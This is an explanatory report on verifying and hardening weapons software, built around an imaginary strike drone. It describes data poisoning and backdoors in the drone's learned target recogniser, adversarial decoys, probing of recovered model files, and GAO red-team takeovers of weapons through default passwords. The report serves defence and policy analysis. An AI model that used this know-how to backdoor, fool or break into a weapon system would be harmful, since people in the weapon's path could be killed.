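# Verifying and hardening weapons software against adversarial manipulation: methods and their technical limits

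## Weapons software and the points where an enemy can manipulate it

Weapons software steers a weapon, interprets its sensors and controls when it fires. Engineers write most of it as explicit instructions, but a growing share consists of neural networks trained on examples. An enemy can look for flaws in both and use them to blind a weapon, divert it or make it fire at the wrong thing. Defenders verify a system by checking that it meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do, and harden it by changing it so that attacks fail or do less damage.

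Militaries already use such software in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a different claim by Central Command, that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* denied that the department's AI selects or strikes targets autonomously. The reports from Ukraine concern drones without an operator link. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in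 Zaporizhzhia, and Kramer, of the New York Times, reported that an experimental AI system had guided it. According to The Insider's summary of the findings, operators had sent the drone towards a gas station and the software selected the final target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls this partial autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of a test about two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut with no human in the loop. McAuliffe doubts this account because other reports describe the quadcopters as pre-programmed.

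### A strike drone, part by part

The running example from here on is an imaginary strike drone with a camera, a radio, an onboard computer and a warhead.

The camera sends pictures to the target recogniser, a neural network. For each picture, the recogniser outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("tank", "truck", "person") and a score between 0 and 1. A guidance program turns the position of the chosen box into steering commands, so if the tank drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left. The autopilot combines those commands with readings from the gyroscopes and the satellite-navigation receiver, and adjusts the motors and control surfaces many times a second. The radio link carries video to the operator and orders back.

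Last comes the firing check, a short program made of rules. It arms the warhead only if all of these hold:

- the label is on the mission's target list;
- the score is above a threshold, say 0.9;
- the drone's position is inside the permitted area;
- the time is inside the permitted window;
- the operator has approved the target.

Drones carry a learned recogniser largely because of jamming. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that when electronic warfare cuts the control channel and satellite navigation, onboard software can take over some of the operator's work. The recogniser is therefore used mostly when no human can correct it. According to interviews by the think tank CSIS, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, autonomous guidance over the last stretch of flight raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%,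 and one mass-produced module cost $50 to $100.

### Written rules and learned weights

The firing check and the autopilot are *program logic*: behaviour that people wrote down as explicit instructions, which others can read and check line by line. (AI tools now draft some of this code. It remains program logic, since a reviewer can still read it. Pentagon rules in force since September 2026 class it as unverified input and require human approval for changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.)

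The recogniser is a *learned component*. Its behaviour comes from weights, often millions of numbers, which multiply and combine the brightness values of the picture until a label and a score come out. Nobody types the weights in. In *training*, a computer starts with arbitrary weights, runs the network on many pictures that people have labelled, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times over. If $f_w(x)$ is the output for picture $x$ with weights $w$, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the size of the error, training looks for weights that make the average error over $N$ examples small:

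$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_w(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Running the trained network on a new picture is called *inference*. In flight, the drone usually does only inference, and its weights stay fixed. An engineer can open the file and read every weight, but no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "tanks have tracks".

A *bug* is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its programmers intended. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something it should not. Many bugs never become vulnerabilities, because no attacker can reach them or gain anything from them. If the drone's firing check miscalculates its time window when a mission runs past midnight, that is a bug. It becomes a vulnerability if an enemy can also shift the drone's clock by transmitting false navigation signals. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*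 quotes two dictionary senses of *exploit*, the flaw itself and a piece of software that takes advantage of it. Here, *exploit* always means such software, or any other prepared input that takes advantage of a flaw.

A *specification* is the precise statement that verification checks the code against. One line of the specification for the firing check might read, "The warhead never arms outside the permitted area." Verification would then show that the code obeys this line for every possible position. *Validation* is the separate job of checking that the specified system does what its users need in real conditions. A drone can obey the line and still kill patients in a clinic if the clinic is inside the permitted area.

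The recogniser is hard even to specify. "Label tanks as tanks" is not a specification until someone defines which arrangements of pixels show a tank, and engineers trained a network because they could not write that definition. Much of what works for the firing check therefore cannot be applied to the recogniser.

### How an attacker differs from an accident

Reliability engineering grew up around random faults such as worn parts, vibration and static on a radio channel. An intelligent attacker breaks its arithmetic.

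Suppose the drone's radio software mishandles exactly one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit field in incoming messages. An attacker who has found that value can trigger the flaw with one message. If interference scrambled ten messages a second at random, the value would turn up about once in 14 years of continuous flight, so a test team that relied on chance would almost certainly miss it.

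Installing redundant computers does little to protect against manipulation. Aircraft designers guard against random faults by installing three computers and using the majority output. If each fails independently on one flight in 1,000, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But three computers that run the same program share its flaws, so a message that defeats one defeats all three. It also defeats every other drone with that software until the software changes.

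The same gap opens up in the recogniser. Training makes the average error small, and an ordinary accuracy test estimates that average on fresh pictures. The attacker wants the maximum instead. If $S(x)$ is the set of pictures that an enemy could produce by altering the scene $x$, the quantity that matters is

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_w(x'),\,y)$$

A network with a low average error can still make very large errors on some inputs, and high accuracy alone does not limit how large those errors can be. An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has designed to produce a wrong output.

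Attackers do face limits. They need knowledge of the system, time to search it, and access to some point where their input gets in.

### The points of attack

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme that tests battlefield AI by attacking it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide deck for the programme, diagrams the path of data through such a system and numbers eight points where an enemy can interfere. The table applies these points to the strike drone and adds two that the diagram leaves unnumbered, the radio link and maintenance access.

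| Point | What an attacker does there | Parts affected first | Number on DARPA's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Places decoys, camouflage or printed patterns in the camera's view | Recogniser | 8 |
| Sensor | Dazzles the camera or transmits false navigation signals | Recogniser, autopilot | 2 |
| Data feed | Corrupts or degrades data on its way from the sensor to the software | Recogniser, guidance | 3, 6 |
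| Training data | Gets altered pictures or labels into the collection before training | Recogniser | 1, 4 |
| Model file | Changes the weights, or probes the model to extract information | Recogniser | 5, 7 |
| Radio link | Jams the link or sends forged orders | Autopilot, firing check | none |
| Maintenance access | Loads altered software through the port that technicians use | Any | none |

The two unnumbered points probably reflect the programme's scope. Bastian includes conventional cyber and electronic attacks only where they make the AI fail. Both points belong on the list for a complete weapon, since an enemy has no reason to limit itself to attacks that do so.

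The points require very different kinds of access. An enemy can change the scene with paint or plywood, without touching the drone's computer. Manipulating the training data (point 1 on the diagram) is slower. The enemy again acts in the physical world, but does so while the other side is still collecting pictures, perhaps long before the drone flies. One possible result is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Maintenance access is the hardest to get, but it is also the most powerful, because whoever can load new software can replace both the recogniser and the firing check.

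The model file faces a risk specific to weapons because they land on enemy territory, where the file can be recovered. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computing module from the wreckage with its object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. Someone who holds a copy of a recogniser can test as many pictures on it as they like in a laboratory until it fails on one. This search for the worst case takes computer time and puts nobody at risk.

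Protecting one point from manipulation tends to make the weapon depend more on another. A drone that needs no radio link is immune to jamming of that link, but it also has no operator who might notice that a "tank" is a decoy. In one of Bastian's planned exercises, for example, the defending team gives a drone enough autonomy to finish its mission under electronic attack, and the attacking team targets its perception.

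Jamming is routine in Ukraine, but there is less evidence of attacks on the learned component. According to Bastian's March 2025 slides, nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and most academic work had left out both physically possible attacks and the full chain of components. The diagram is best read as a guide to where to look for vulnerabilities. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

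Manipulation at any of these earlier points can also affect the firing check at the end of the chain. The check gets its label and score from the recogniser, its position and perhaps its time from navigation signals, and the operator's approval by radio. A proof that the check applies its five rules correctly is useful, but it cannot show that the five inputs are true.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

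The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The latest published version took effect on 25 January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which meant by early September. No new text appears to have become public by early December. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing.

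Under the 2023 text, whether the example drone counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. If the operator selects a particular tank and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a "specific target group". An autonomous strike drone needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need.

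The technical requirements cover both classes. Verification and testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or refer back to the operator. The firing check partly implements this rule in code. Designers must protect the hardware and software from anyone who tries to read or alter them, using cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms proportionate to the possible harm. Any AI on board must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Changes made after the first operational tests require further testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

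The directive's definition of failure includes coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, so an enemy who fools the recogniser has caused a failure that the designers had a duty to make unlikely. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of risk consistent with the mission, but it gives no failure rate and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements of a weapon. For the AI elements, the corresponding task is to derive testable requirements from the department's ethical principles, which are broad headings such as "reliable" and "governable".

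Practice varies across Pentagon AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of them, including target recognition. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or decision tools that the directive does not cover. For weapons it does cover, the 2023 text makes the service that owns the weapon responsible for monitoring.

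## Why flaws in complex program logic are hard to remove

Anyone with the source code can read every instruction in the drone's autopilot and firing check. Programmers still leave flaws in such code, reviewers overlook them, and armies sometimes keep using a weapon after someone has reported a flaw. These failures have several causes, which call for different remedies.

### The number of paths

A *path* is the sequence of instructions that a program executes in one run. Every yes/no decision can double the number of possible paths. If the autopilot asks only whether the battery is low, it has two paths, and if it also asks whether the radio link is up, it has four. With 300 independent decisions the number is

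$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

A program with 300 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^300 possible paths, about twenty billion times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real autopilots contain far more than 300 decisions.

Exhaustive testing is impractical even for much smaller programs. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider a 1,000-line program with a yes/no branch every ten lines, which has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, paths. A computer testing a billion paths a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Loops would add more paths.

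Path counts overstate the problem when decisions are unrelated, because testers can check each decision on its own and ignore the combinations. The hard flaws appear only when several decisions each go a particular way. If random test inputs send each decision either way equally often, a flaw that depends on ten decisions appears in one test out of 1,024, and a flaw that depends on thirty appears in about one out of a billion. An attacker who has studied the code does not have to rely on chance to trigger such a flaw.

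### Interactions, reused code and gaps in the specification

Two parts can each work correctly and still fail together. Suppose the drone's recogniser takes 0.2 seconds to process a picture, and the firing check combines the resulting label with the drone's position when the label arrives. At 50 metres a second, the drone has moved 10 metres since the camera took the picture. Near the boundary of the permitted area, the check can therefore combine a label from a picture taken outside the area with a position inside it, even though both parts meet their specifications. Ten parts have 45 pairings to check and a hundred have 4,950, and some faults involve three or more parts.

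Attackers can also combine several flaws of low or moderate risk into one serious attack. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, calls this "vulnerability chaining". A team that ranks flaws one at a time will tend to leave these lower-risk flaws unfixed.

According to the same review, many US weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities. Flaws in such software can go unnoticed for decades. In 2026 Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, the programmer Niels Provos confirmed that he had made the mistake as a doctoral student. He said most hackers would not have looked there because they would have assumed that others had already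 checked the code thoroughly. Reusing popular code has benefits, since it gets more scrutiny than a contractor's private code. But an enemy can study a public component without capturing a weapon, and an attack on one flaw in it may work against many weapons.

Verification also cannot find mistakes in the specification itself. Symons and Horner define an error as a failure to do what the specification demands. By that definition, a program that does everything specified and something extra contains no error, even if the extra behavior gives an attacker a hidden way in. If a technician left an undocumented radio command in the drone's software, the software would still pass verification unless someone had specified that the drone must accept no other commands.

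Weapons programmes have often lacked that kind of requirement. Pentagon officials told GAO that many current weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirements when development began. Testers said that before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid security assessments because they had no such requirements to meet. Poor requirements were already a problem in the early 1990s, when a GAO review of mission-critical defence software listed ill-defined and changing requirements among the recurring faults, along with a failure to test whole systems together. GAO's example was an upgrade of the Cheyenne Mountain command centre that was running eight years late.

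### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly check all other programs for flaws in their logic. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that, for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every given program has it.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever arm a warhead outside the permitted area. To find out whether a program P stops on a given input, we could write a new program that runs P on that input in a sealed simulation and then arms the warhead outside the area. The new program would break the rule only if P stops, so checking it would reveal whether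 P stops. This method would work for every program and input, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem applies to methods that must work on *every* program, so it does not rule out proving a particular program correct. The drone's firing check, for example, makes five comparisons and has no loops. The comparisons have 32 possible combinations of results, only one of which should arm the warhead, and an engineer could check all 32 by hand. To work within the theorem's limits, some practical checking tools return "don't know" on hard cases or reject some sound programs, while others accept only programs written in a restricted style.

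A large number of possible states does not by itself prevent a proof. Symons and Horner report that model checkers, which search a system's possible states and can treat many of them as a group, have verified hardware circuits with at least $10^{50}$ states. Another model checker found design errors in a control system meant to steady buildings during earthquakes. The errors would have made some buildings less safe.

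Symons and Horner also argue the stronger claim that nobody can completely verify any software that does arithmetic. Their proof requires the program to match every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic, including exotic ones with elements beyond the ordinary whole numbers. They acknowledge that some people would say those structures are not what anyone means by arithmetic. The drone's computer uses fixed-length numbers, of which there are only finitely many, so this result seems to have little bearing on weapons.

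Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to real computers. A checker could in principle go through every state of a real computer's memory. But one kilobyte has about $10^{2466}$ states, which makes this impractical for most weapons software.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery was on duty but never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

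After the radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next, and the system looked only in that part of the sky, called the *range gate*. The prediction needed the time in seconds, but the system's clock counted in whole tenths of a second, so the computer had to convert the count, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, one tenth repeats without end (0.000110011001100…), as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the remaining digits.

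GAO does not spell out where the cut fell, but its figures fit a value with 23 binary places after the point. Since $2^{23}$ is 8,388,608, a tenth of it is 838,860.8, and the computer dropped the final 0.8. The loss for each tick of the clock was therefore

$$\frac{0.8}{8{,}388{,}608} \approx 9.54 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}$$

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, which gives an error of 0.343 seconds. With 24 places, the error would have been 0.13 seconds. The same calculation reproduces the other clock errors GAO reported.

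| Hours of running | Clock ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate according to GAO (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are less certain. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO puts the Scud's speed at 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The conclusion holds with either figure. Israeli data had shown the gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours, and Patriot officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The error grows linearly, so the shift would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours and 250 percent after 100 hours.

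This failure came from an assumption about how the system would be used, not from the number of paths. The computer repeated the same conversion millions of times, as programmed. The army had designed the Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe and to stay at one site for only a few hours, but then used it at fixed sites in the Gulf against missiles more than twice as fast. A day-long test would probably have exposed the flaw. GAO reports that the army conducted an endurance test after the war.

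The army also knew about the flaw beforehand. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times". It didn't specify how long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

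Nothing in GAO's account suggests that Iraq knew of the flaw. An enemy that did know could have exploited it by launching missiles so often that crews were afraid to switch the system off.

### Does autonomy make weapons easier to hack?

*Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) cites the Patriot and other software disasters to argue against fielding autonomous weapons at all.

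1. Supporters of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, say that these weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who suffer from stress and sometimes act outside the chain of command.
2. To obey those laws, a weapon must pick out the facts that matter in a given situation, which philosophers call the *frame problem*. It must also represent the scene well enough to tell, for example, a civilian from a disguised fighter.
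3. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
4. Complex software has more bugs, and some bugs let attackers take control.
5. The harm from hijacked weapons would far outweigh the benefit of weapons that always follow orders, so the moral case for deploying them fails.

Klincewicz illustrates the frame problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to save a battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its successor is programmed to consider side effects, and the bomb goes off while it is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Klincewicz argues that a weapon cannot determine what is relevant from a short list of if-then rules alone, like the drone's firing check.

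The link between complexity and bugs has support. Klincewicz cites research from 1990 that found a strong correlation, and simple arithmetic shows why the number of bugs matters. If a program has $n$ bugs and each independently gives an attacker a way in with probability $p$, the chance of at least one way in is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 10 percent with 100 bugs, 63 percent with 1,000 and over 99.99 percent with 10,000. But engineers can lower $p$ without simplifying the program by isolating the parts that matter most from the parts an attacker can reach, as DARPA's HACMS programme did on a helicopter.

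Klincewicz presents it as one of the basics of computer security that there is "no computer system that cannot be broken into", but this claim is less well supported than the previous one. The supporting examples are real, such as militants in Iraq recording the video feeds of Predator drones, but they show only that particular systems failed, not that every system must. GAO's 2018 review makes a similar claim, that no system can be completely secure, and also gives no argument for it.

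Klincewicz allows an exception for weapons with no communication link, which would be "difficult if not impossible to hijack" but suited mainly to stable settings such as deserts or open water. The war in Ukraine has not borne out that limit on their use, because jamming there has pushed armies towards drones that can finish an attack without a link. A weapon without a link can also still be manipulated through its camera.

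Klincewicz sets machine learning aside in a footnote, but in the example drone, much of the complexity he expects to find in written code is in the recogniser's weights. A decoy can fool the recogniser even if the code has no bugs. His argument therefore omits one of the main ways to manipulate such a weapon, and a ban on radio links would not prevent it.

The paper also does not discuss formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification. The paper's best example of a dangerous bug is the buffer overflow, in which incoming data spill out of the memory reserved for them and may carry an attacker's commands. Proof can rule out this kind of bug in a given program. Albon (2025) reports in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that DARPA was pushing the armed services to adopt formal verification tools more widely.

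The paper's final weighing of harms rests on an assumption, acknowledged in another footnote, that hacked weapons would do more damage than soldiers who break the rules. I don't see how this can justify "never deploy" without numbers for both harms. The argument does give designers a good reason to keep weapon-release software small.

### Why known flaws stay in weapons

Removing a flaw from a weapon takes much longer than writing the correction. Officials from one US programme told GAO's 2018 reviewers that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing takes this long because a change to one part can affect others, and a bad patch to a missile could be catastrophic. Patching the drone's navigation software, for example, may change the timing of its position readings, which would affect both the autopilot and the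 firing check. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after such changes, but weapons in service keep the old flaw during the tests.

Distance and downtime also delay fixes. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular places. During the 1991 Gulf War, each software change put a Patriot battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

Sometimes nobody applies a fix that already exists. GAO describes a test in which the developers had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to apply it. In another test, the attacking team used ten flaws that earlier assessments had listed. Both weapons were still in development, so their makers had time to fix the flaws before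 fielding. These cases show how a known flaw can survive, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in weapons in service.

Older weapons are harder to repair because their designers gave little thought to attack. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably has a whole generation of such systems, and that adding security late costs more than designing it in. The backlog extends to the networks around these weapons. In September 2026, the general in charge of defending Pentagon networks blamed decades of delayed maintenance for leaving them in "potential peril" (Harper, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

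Commercial components add another difficulty because their makers usually announce patches publicly. GAO points out that these announcements give attackers a roadmap. While a weapon waits months for a tested patch, attackers can look up the flaw it still contains.

### How AI changed the search for flaws in 2026

AI tools have made flaws much easier to find. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. Counts differ slightly by method. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had counted 48,150 for all of 2025.

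VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted research, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Part of the increase has other causes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), whose forecast for the year had been exceeded by autumn, noted that cataloguers had also been entering old records and that the world has more software.

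Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4 percent by VulnCheck's estimate. In the first half of the year, published flaws rose by 45 percent and exploited ones by 10 percent, according to the Russian article *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). Attackers exploited flaws that AI helped to find no more often than others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported that 14 out of 1,061 were exploited, or 1.3 percent.

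The 1.4 percent figure covers only publicly disclosed flaws known to have been exploited, so it does not measure the risk to a weapon. A state that finds a flaw in an enemy's missile has good reason to keep it secret and save it for a war.

Fast exploitation is more worrying for weapons that are patched slowly. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used about 23 percent of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, so even an instant response to the announcement would have come too late for those.

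Flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos to secure important software. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and its public ledger listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes by 2 November, as VulnCheck's hostile review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), noted. A further 4,866 flaws were with the maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

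Those numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat, because most of the 37,966 were candidates that no human had yet checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a newer total of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched, or about one in eight. People remain the bottleneck because somebody has to confirm each report, write a correction and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Some reports waste that effort. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

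Companies that control their own code and can update it quickly have done far better. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and its own staff had found 401 of the 433, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the exploitation figures, thinks AI currently favours defenders because software makers can find their flaws before attackers do.

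Whether that holds for weapons depends largely on timing. Before fielding, the maker has the source code, can scan it as often as it likes and has no deployed weapons to recall. After fielding, an enemy may have a captured copy and use similar tools on it, while every correction has to wait for months of testing. The Pentagon has used Mythos to find and patch flaws in government software, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that such tools speed up both patching and exploitation, according to CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps*. For a weapon that its owners can patch only slowly, the faster exploitation may well outweigh the faster patching. It therefore makes sense to run these tools before the design is frozen and again whenever a better model appears, since a clean scan does not prove that the software has no flaws.

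## What testing and red teams can establish

Testers run a system on chosen inputs and watch for failures. Red teams are people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Either group can prove that a flaw exists by finding one. A search that finds no flaws is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how the group chose its inputs and how long it searched.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

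Suppose the makers of the strike drone want to show that it malfunctions on fewer than one mission in 10,000. They fly $n$ test missions and see no malfunction. If the true chance of a malfunction is $p$ on each mission, and the missions are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The testers rule out any value of $p$ that would make the clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for small $p$ gives

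$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ missions without a failure, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty clean missions therefore give an upper limit of 5 percent. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean missions, or four years of testing at 20 flights a day. If one mission fails, the total required rises to about 47,000. If engineers then correct the software, it is strictly a new program, and testers have to restart the count.

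Some systems need far lower failure rates. Civil aviation authorities expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this. Running 1,000 copies side by side would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a possible solution, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, modest tests of each would support a very strong claim about the whole system. But showing that they fail independently would take about as much testing as before.

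Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean run should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with almost no knowledge of a program and sees it run for $t$ hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another $x$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Claiming more requires evidence from outside the test, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof.

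A computer can simulate 30,000 drone missions in a day, but the results are useful only if the simulated drone fails where the real one would. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reviews test plans for major weapons. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy that year, both times because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality.

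### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The rule of three assumes that test inputs turn up as often as they will in use. Write $D(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ occurs, and $F$ for the set of inputs that trigger a flaw. The failure rate that testing can bound is

$$p = \sum_{x \in F} D(x)$$

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from $D$, so if $F$ contains even one input that the attacker can find and deliver, the attack can succeed every time, however small $p$ is.

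The flaw in the drone's radio software is triggered by one value among 4.3 billion. Testers who send 30,000 random messages have about one chance in 140,000 of hitting that value, so they will almost certainly see no failures and report a failure rate below one in 10,000. Their report is correct for random messages, whose true failure rate is far lower still, but it does not cover an enemy who already knows the value.

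Testing can rule out the attack only if the testers try every value and show that $F$ is empty. This is practical for a single field, which takes about 12 hours at 100,000 messages a second. If the flaw depends on two such fields together, the same equipment would need nearly six million years.

Testers are more likely to find flaws if they concentrate on inputs that often cause trouble, such as overlong messages or values just outside a permitted range. Fuzzing automates this by generating huge numbers of malformed inputs and keeping those that make the program behave in new ways. It finds many more flaws than random sampling does, but the statistical bound no longer applies because the inputs don't resemble ordinary use.

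A red team is similarly limited by time. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled team needs 1,000 hours on average to find a particular flaw, and is equally likely to find it in each hour until it does. The chance of finding it within $h$ hours is then $1-e^{-h/1000}$. A team working for one 40-hour week has a 4 percent chance. An equally skilled enemy team working for a year, or 2,000 hours, has an 86 percent chance. Testers can therefore learn something from a failed attack about how much effort an enemy would need, but very little about whether a flaw exists.

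### What Pentagon testers found between 2012 and 2017

The fullest public account of red-team results on weapons is still GAO's 2018 review. The auditors read cybersecurity assessments of selected weapons that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017, mostly late in development. They also interviewed officials from every military test organisation, the National Security Agency and nine programme offices, which each manage the purchase of particular weapons. GAO chose the nine offices to cover every service and to include weapons that connect to many others, so their answers do not represent all programmes. GAO did not name the weapons, for reasons of secrecy.

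Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from carrying out its mission. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' screens and could watch the operators react. A third showed users an instruction to insert two quarters to continue.

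The testers mostly used basic methods. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. Scanning one system, a routine first step that lists what is running on it, raised safety concerns serious enough to end the test. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy with months to spend does not care whether a password takes hours or days to break.

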